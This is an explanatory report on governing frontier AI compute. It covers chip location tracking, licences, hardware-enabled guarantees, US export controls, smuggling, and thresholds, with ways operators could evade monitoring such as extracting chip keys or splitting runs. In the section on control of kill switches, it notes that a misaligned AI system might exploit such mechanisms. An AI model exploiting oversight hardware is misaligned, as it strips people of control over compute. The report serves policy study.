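If a chip replies to a server's signal within one millisecond, it is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. The owner can add a delay to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The main weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that an owner who extracted the chip's key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

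Some of Nvidia's data-centre customers already run a simpler version. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the customer installs, estimates a chip's location from network delays and data about the hardware. It was voluntary at first, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building. Nvidia says the software can't switch a chip off (Wccftech's *NVIDIA's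 Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025), so the company's main leverage over a customer is the supply of further chips.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

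The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods that differ greatly in strength, including on-site inspections, statements by the company and location signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post by a writer with no legal background, points out that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement.

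Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but it had become much more likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips elsewhere, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

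Even a perfect tracking system would miss most frontier training, because most AI compute is in the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not apply. Tracking location also would not show what a chip is used for, since a chip that stays in its registered building could be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a dangerous model the next.

### Licences and workload checks

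A licence would require a developer to get permission before a large training run. The regulator could examine the planned amount of compute, the protection against theft and the audit results for the developer's previous model. The EU AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require one. The closest existing rule is the November export rule, which according to Jones Day also covers the use of rented chips to train models for companies tied to embargoed countries.

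Cloud companies could help enforce a licence by refusing to start a training run without one, or by cutting off a customer that broke its terms. Sastry and colleagues don't want the cloud companies to decide who qualifies, because the companies earn money from the customers they approve. A regulator would make that decision and the company would carry it out. A stop order doesn't have to destroy the work already done, since developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. But developers would still have to pay for idle chips, and they would probably go to court over a long delay.

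The cloud company has to look at how a customer uses its chips to know whether the customer is keeping to its licence. It already records chip-hours for billing and knows which chips are connected to each other. If the total chip-hours are too low, these records can rule out a frontier run. Network traffic gives a further clue, because chips that serve the public constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips in training mostly read data stored nearby. But a customer that disguised a training run as several smaller jobs might deceive a cloud company that saw only these patterns.

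Inspecting a customer's jobs more closely conflicts with the customer's privacy. Anthropic, for example, would not want Amazon, a competitor, to examine its code or training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that the developer attach a declaration to each job, stating whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the parameters and data. Security features in the chips could then check the declaration and issue a certificate. This could keep trade secrets from the operator, but only if nobody has tampered with the hardware, because a compromised chip could send data without logging it. Where a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, the operator would be checking its own company, so an outsider would have to verify the result.

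### Shavit's scheme, step by step

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way inspectors might check how a developer trained a model without trusting the developer's account or learning its secrets. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The scheme has five steps.

1. Governments track the supply of data-centre AI chips, so that nobody can build up a large number of unlisted ones.
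2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights (the parameters) in its memory. The chip keeps a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the weights had been different.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the code, the settings, a record of the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
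4. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their hashes. The developer must match each one to a declared run.
5. Inspectors check that the transcript is genuine by repeating short, randomly chosen stretches of the training. If they start from one saved copy and apply the stated data and settings, they should arrive very close to the next copy. They can then see whether the run kept to the rules.

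Inspectors can find a large hidden run with surprisingly few chips. Suppose a developer has 1.74 million H100s, about the size of the fleet that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and secretly trains on 100,000 of them. A chip picked at random has a 5.74% chance of having taken part. The chance that inspectors pick $n$ chips and miss the run every time is

$$(1-0.0574)^n$$

This falls below 5% when $n$ is 51. If only half the run's chips took a snapshot during the run, the inspectors would need 103. A run on fewer chips is harder to catch in one inspection, but it takes longer, which gives inspectors more opportunities to catch it.

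Checking transcripts is more difficult. The method builds on "proof-of-learning", a technique for showing that someone performed the training that produced a model. Two genuine runs on the same data can differ slightly because of rounding and the order in which chips finish their work, so inspectors have to accept small differences without letting a developer invent a transcript to fit forbidden weights. The developer must also trust the computer on which the inspectors repeat the training, because the transcript contains the developer's most valuable secrets. Ideally, the inspectors would learn only whether the run was permitted.

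The scheme also assumes that the developer can't alter the chip's software without detection, that the list of chips is nearly complete and that dangerous models still need large numbers of data-centre chips. Because inspectors arrive after the snapshots are taken, they might not find a violation until the model already exists. The threat of punishment could deter the developer, but the scheme can't stop the run.

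Later researchers have proposed more secure ways to record what chips do, but checking the training itself remains an unsolved problem. Three years after Shavit's paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the available mechanisms, still rates proof-of-training methods as needing research and development.

### Building the rule into the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms can also enforce a rule directly. A manufacturer could let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group but only slowly with chips outside it. The owner could then use each group normally but couldn't combine many groups for efficient frontier training. This would reveal nothing about the owner's work, but it could obstruct harmless scientific computing on the same scale.

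In a more flexible design, a small extra processor on the chip would hold a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. Several parties could also share control, so a large run would begin only after a regulator, an auditor and perhaps an international body had each signed the request electronically. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one person's authorisation. They call hardware enforcement "highly speculative" and say its reliability is unproven.

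The most detailed recent design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a "guarantee processor". The processor sits between the chip and everything outside the enclosure, so it can observe all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. It can sign a statement about the work, for example that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the model or the data. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, and it could also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

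This would address one weakness in Shavit's scheme. The processor could record training as it happened, so inspectors would have to reconstruct less from occasional snapshots. With suitable rules installed, it could also block a run that exceeded a limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how a group of such chips could count the operations in a shared training run. But someone would still have to manufacture the enclosures, test them against skilled attackers and persuade developers and governments to trust them.

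Any hardware requirement would also take time to become effective. If sales of computing power keep growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, chips sold in the first year of a new requirement would account for about 60% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year. The older chips would still leave a serious gap, because a frontier run needs only a small fraction of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers adding devices to existing chips, but inspectors would first have to find those chips.

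### Who controls the switch?

A mechanism that lets a regulator stop a chip could let a thief or a hostile government stop it too. Anyone who stole the key for renewing licences might shut down thousands of data-centre chips at once, including ones that hospitals or banks depend on. Sastry and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might exploit the same feature. The flexHEG designers reduce the danger by making the tamper response self-contained, so that nobody can trigger it remotely, and by favouring open-source designs that outsiders can inspect. However, they also want to update the rules as AI changes, and whoever can approve an update could add a new restriction to every chip unless the design prevents it.

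Those who lawfully control access to compute might also abuse that power. A government could deny compute to a company that criticised it, or large developers could lobby for conditions that only they could meet. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would make it harder for one of them to allow a dangerous run alone, but would also let each of them block harmless work.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and reserve compute controls for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate. They should also review the thresholds at least once a year and write limits into law, with public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, public reports and a right to challenge decisions in court.

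Limiting the controls to data-centre AI chips would do most to protect ordinary people's privacy, because these made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. It would do little to protect the trade secrets of the companies that use them. The privacy-protecting methods might do so, but the strongest ones still need research. Legal limits are the main safeguard against abuse, but they work only if the government obeys its courts. Even then, if a shutdown takes effect immediately and the court case lasts six months, a company may lose its customers before a judge orders officials to restore its access. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a court's approval before a shutdown, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

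## Can compute controls be evaded or outgrown?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These export controls are the largest attempt by any government to decide who gets AI compute, so they are the best available test of whether this kind of policy works. However, they target a rival country and don't limit how many chips American developers can buy.

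### Four years of changing rules

The first rules required a licence to sell China any chip that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with versions for China such as the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover such chips in October 2023, about seven months after Nvidia introduced the H800. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the department required a licence for those too in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but by then the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and restricted H20 imports itself.

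The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to extend the controls worldwide. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and would have controlled exports of some models' parameters as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

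In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A January rule let officials judge each application separately, on several conditions, including that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Over the six months to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If most of these were H200s, officials approved sales of about twice as much computing power in those six months as Chinese customers had officially bought from Nvidia since 2022.

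In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips each company may buy must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them across the border.

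Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips that month without giving a reason. In early December 2026, American rules still allowed sales of the H200 case by case, but not of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The November rule on rented compute was in force, and Congress seemed likely to pass stricter controls with the annual defence bill. Neither a Chinese developer planning a three-year project nor an American official estimating China's future compute could have predicted most of this.

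### How much compute China got anyway

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news reports allege diversions of almost 300,000. Epoch assumes these cases could be 10% to 80% of the total, and checks its estimate against a separate one of sales on China's grey market.

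Two other estimates are lower, but all the intervals overlap. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) introduced a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, with a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their work to 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's medians suggest that smuggling tripled, from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

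Even so, China has a small share of the world's compute. Chinese companies officially owned about 5% at the end of 2025, and adding the smuggled chips would bring the total to only about 8%.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this share suggests. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. At least some Chinese developers probably used restricted chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips.

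### What the controls can take credit for

The controls have almost certainly made compute scarcer and more expensive in China. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other countries affected by the rules had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch traces about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 to China, roughly half that share. Some of the difference would have appeared without controls, because American companies began spending heavily on data centres.

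Chinese executives say the restrictions hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When the United States restricted rented compute in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The cancelled contract is stronger evidence than the executives' statements, because companies have an interest in complaining about rules they want lifted.

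It is much harder to say how many of the seven months are due to the controls. Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. And since July 2025 Beijing has kept out large numbers of chips that Washington was willing to sell, so an estimate that attributed all of China's chip shortage to American controls would overstate their effect.

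DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that China could buy legally until October 2023. V3 shows that a skilled team can do a lot with modest hardware. It is often cited as proof that the controls failed, but it offers little evidence of how a consistent set of controls would have worked.

### Did the controls create a competitor?

Opponents of the controls argue that they gave Chinese companies a reason to stop buying American chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. According to the column, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the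 first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

But Huawei is growing from a very low base, and Nvidia is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. If all those 572,000 chips had been Ascend 950s, they would have equalled about 290,000 H100s. In the following quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs for Google equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also arrives at 4%, even though it assumes Huawei would make 2 million chips that year, far more than it would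 at its first-half pace.

The United States and its allies also restrict the machines and memory needed to make advanced chips. The chip ban gives China a reason to make its own chips, and these controls make that harder. Huawei has orders to fill, but its manufacturer, SMIC, is limited to an older production process, and China makes little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about SMIC and expected it to have enough capacity for millions of Ascend chips. But Huawei had also relied on a stockpile of chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and that stockpile was about to run out. If Huawei has to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch.

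So the controls probably encouraged Chinese chipmaking, which Beijing had already been subsidising for years, but they have also limited how far it can advance. The satellite comparison is weakest here, because European satellite makers did not depend on machines that the United States and its allies could withhold. Chinese companies still prefer to train on Western chips, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The restrictions could also provoke retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

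### The same capability from less compute

A seven-month lag is compatible with a large difference in compute because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, by improving the model's design, the training method and the data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year, though the paper's interval of five to 14 months allows anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with Ho as lead author, compared models by their test scores and found faster rates of improvement.

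If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take this much after $t$ years:

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{g^t}$$

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The two estimates, threefold and sixfold progress a year, differ by a factor of eight after three years. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. The roughly 750 H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies under the November export rule would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. After three years of progress, they could train the same capability in less than five months at the slower rate, or 18 days at the faster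 one.

These averages probably exaggerate what a small developer can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements separately and found that most of the gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Progress for small models was much slower than the usual estimates imply. If so, better algorithms mainly help companies that already have a lot of compute.

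The same calculation helps explain the Chinese lag. After seven months of progress at these rates, a follower can match a model using between a third and a half of the original compute. A Chinese company could do that by concentrating its chips on one large run, even if the country had far less compute overall.

### More training after the first stage

Language models used to be trained mostly by predicting text. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, the more capable model, probably took less compute to train, though OpenAI has not published the totals. Epoch's explanation is that reinforcement learning was improving models much more than further text prediction for the same compute,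 but OpenAI lacked the time or chips to do it at scale on a model as big as GPT-4.5. A regulator who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Epoch expected the effect to be temporary, because OpenAI would soon have enough compute to scale up both stages.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how little compute the extra stage could take. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula $6ND$, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of the 2.8 million it had used for V3. It also reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

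The law can deal with part of this problem by counting every stage of training, as California's SB 53 does. It includes reinforcement learning and other later changes in a model's total training compute, even when the developer began with an earlier model. Recognising reinforcement learning from outside may be harder, because most of the chips are generating answers, just as they do when serving customers. A cloud company that looked only for the usual signs of training could miss it.

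### Compute spent on answers

A developer can also improve results without further training by giving a model more compute each time it is used, so that it can write a longer chain of thought or make many attempts and pick the best. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a reasoning test, tried a preview version of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of compute per use. With the same training compute, the model scored 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher level, which was about 172 times as much.

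This makes training compute a worse measure of what a customer can do with a model, but it doesn't make chips less important. Someone who needs 172 times as much compute for each answer needs more chips or much more time. A government that restricts access to chips would still limit how many difficult tasks a group could carry out at once. A rule that applies only to the original training run would not impose that limit.

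### Learning from another model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model can learn from solutions that took a lot of compute to discover. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, around 10^19 FLOP, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. But Alibaba had already used far more compute to train the original model, and the improvement was mainly in one kind of problem.

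In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is accurate, part of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency depended on American compute. Developers can close suspicious accounts and hide a model's chain of thought, but they can't withhold its answers from paying customers.

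Compute thresholds work poorly for distilled models, since a strong student model may need very little training of its own. To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A training run like the one for *s1* would still have cost far too little to be covered.

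### Training spread over many sites

If developers could train a frontier model on many small groups of chips, inspectors could no longer find the training run by looking for one enormous data centre. The main obstacle is that chips ordinarily share their adjustments to the model after every step, which takes very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing. In their tests with eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

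Public attempts to train over the internet are still small. In 2024 Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. This took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. A wealthy developer could use much more compute by linking a few large data centres of its own, and Google has trained its Gemini models across several sites. But splitting up a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a chip registry could still reveal that someone owned enough of them.

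A rule can also apply its limit to several sites combined. The November export rule does this for "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. This would cover a cloud company that divided a Chinese customer's chips among three of its buildings. A group that rented from ten unrelated companies would be harder to catch, because someone would have to notice that the ten companies' customers were working together.

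### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight model was, on average, about three months behind the best model of any kind. A year earlier, it had estimated the lag at about one year. The October figure is now more than a year old, and a few large releases of open-weight or closed models could change it considerably. It also relies on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers train with those tests in mind.

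This lag was shorter than the Chinese one, even though many of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The two averages cover different sets of models, and for much of 2023 and 2024 the leading open-weight models came from Meta, an American company with plenty of compute.

The lag matters for compute controls because once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips to run the model can use it without having to train their own. They can also usually train away its safeguards for very little money. A government that wanted to delay access for more than a few months would have to restrict the release of models as well as their training.

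### Are 10^25 and 10^26 the right thresholds?

Only a few models had reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in late 2023. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the three state laws later adopted. At the time of the order, no known model had used that much training compute.

Many more models will pass both thresholds as spending grows. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. Better algorithms also let other developers reach the capability that first worried lawmakers while staying below the threshold.

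Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised both numbers in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger older ones, and a count of training operations leaves out data quality and the compute a model uses to answer questions. Governments had also given little evidence for the numbers they chose. She recommended updating the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Cohere trained models and might have faced such rules itself, but what happened later with R1 and GPT-5 supports much of her argument.

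Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the main paper on governing compute with Sastry, defends thresholds for a limited purpose in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written with Leonie Koessler. A regulator can't thoroughly test every new model, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to examine. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should test a model before deciding which safeguards its developer needs, rather than rely on compute alone.

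Their defence works well against the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because the next test can release them. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the line, which may never get a second test. The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. The provider of a model above the line can also argue that it is not a systemic risk. The state laws grant no such power to add models. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027, which the legislature would then have to enact.

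Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. But a moving threshold would stop covering older frontier models even if they were still dangerous, and it would not cover copies of them made with little compute.

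### The first developer and everyone after it

Whether compute controls will keep working despite these trends depends on whom the government wants to control. The first developer to reach a new capability usually needs far more compute than later ones, because many of its experiments fail and it has no better model to learn from. It also benefits from new algorithms, which it can apply to more chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the companies with the most compute to discover most dangerous capabilities first, even as the cost of any given capability falls.

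Developers who trail the frontier pose a different problem, because matching an earlier result gets cheaper over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, matching the result of a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $100 million in early 2024 would cost about $3.7 million three years later. If chips also provided 35% more computing power per dollar each year, the cost would fall to about $1.5 million. Thousands of companies and some criminal groups could afford that. To stop them all, a government would have to regulate ever smaller amounts of compute, until the rules covered ordinary businesses and universities.

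Controls on the few companies at the frontier can therefore last much longer than controls on everyone else. For later developers, scarce chips mostly cause a delay, whose length depends on how quickly algorithms improve and whether someone publishes a model's parameters. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the delay to prepare, for example by giving defenders early access to a model that can find flaws in software. Even a seven-month lead could be enough to repair the most important programs before attackers had a similar model, but only if the first developer told someone what its model could do.

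## What would change if frontier compute had different owners?

Licences, chip registries and workload checks leave American compute with the companies that own it now. Other proposals would add new owners, split up existing ones or give the public a vote in their decisions. Public compute programmes and competition law would spread compute among more holders, while public ownership and an exclusive international project would put it under one authority.

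| Proposal | Legal instrument | Who would decide how the compute is used | Effect on the number of holders | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Spending law | Public agencies and site operators | Adds a few | US pilot; CalCompute at the planning stage; EU gigafactories authorised |
| Structural separation | Act of Congress | Cloud companies and whoever rents from them | Splits companies that own both clouds and models | Academic proposal |
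| Equal access | Act of Congress | Cloud customers, on published terms | Same owners, more renters | Academic proposal |
| 50% public stake | Tax law | Company boards with public directors | One shareholder in every large AI company | In a Senate committee |
| Full nationalisation | Act of Congress, with compensation | The government | One owner | Idea only |
| Data-centre moratorium | Act of Congress | The present owners | Freezes it | Bill, not passed |
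| Single international project | Treaty | Member states | One, if the treaty bans all others | Proposal |

### Public compute

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free computing time. The National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since January 2024. Researchers propose projects, and reviewers choose which ones receive time. The pilot started with computing power equivalent to a few thousand H100s, some of it donated by Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. On 4,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about two years.

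In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, on a full version of the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to shared computing. Anthropic spent about that annual amount on compute in 2023, and more than 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026. In 2023 and 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to make the programme permanent.

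In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) point out that the plans for NAIRR left open whether the government would own the computers or rent them. They want a "public option", a government cloud that would compete with the private ones and put pressure on their prices. If the government only rents computing time from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its money will strengthen the companies the public option was meant to compete with.

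California's SB 53 also provides for a consortium to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law does not set how many chips CalCompute should have.

The European Union has much larger plans. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, costing around €20 billion in total. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules for their shared supercomputers so that the EU could help pay for the sites. Companies would build and run them. The EU would cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries would cover at least as much. In return, public bodies would receive a share of the computing time. No gigafactory was running by December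 2026.

If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the five sites together would equal 1.25 million H100s, about 70% of the fleet OpenAI used at the end of 2025. One site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. But €20 billion is only about nine days of the five hyperscalers' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, and the private fleets will have grown by the time the gigafactories open. A gigafactory would also have many customers, and few of them could use the whole site for weeks at a time.

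A gigafactory could support a serious training run, but the NAIRR pilot could not. Even a small programme can help with oversight, because researchers need far less compute to test a model than to train one. Academics can use it to run open-weight models and test new evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute already has priority access to public supercomputers. But however many chips the government owns, an auditor still needs OpenAI to grant access to its unreleased models.

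Public compute may also create new work for regulators. A customer using a whole gigafactory could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day. The operator would need to know what its customers were training, just as a private cloud company would.

### Separating clouds from models

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a few companies control both the cloud services AI developers need and many of the products those developers compete with. They propose rules like those governments have long applied to railways and telephone networks. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in, because a railway that owned a coal mine might treat other mines' coal worse. A similar law for AI would bar a cloud company from also making models and applications.

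If a rule barred cloud companies from building models, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind, and an independent DeepMind would probably rent compute as Anthropic does. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, would face the same choice. Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether to separate clouds from chip design, because combining the two may have advantages. Google's cloud business could therefore keep its TPUs. A developer that built data centres only for its own use could escape a rule written for cloud companies.

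Separating DeepMind from its compute supplier would help a government that wanted to inspect training, because the supplier would hold DeepMind's usage records and could cut off its access. However, the supplier would be reluctant to lose such a large customer.

Equal-access rules would be a milder remedy. Google could keep DeepMind but would have to sell compute to DeepMind's competitors on the same terms, with published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider such rules harder to enforce. An official can easily see whether a company owns both a cloud and a model developer, but has to investigate prices and service to find out whether the cloud favours its own developer. Customers may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

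A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with compute controls. If a developer broke the terms of its training licence, the cloud company might have to choose between refusing the customer and obeying the equal-access rule. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that such rules have limited exceptions, and a law would need one for a regulator's stop order. They also want common technical standards so that customers can move easily between clouds. These would make developers less dependent on one supplier, but also make it easier to hide a training run by splitting it among several.

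### The cloud companies' stakes

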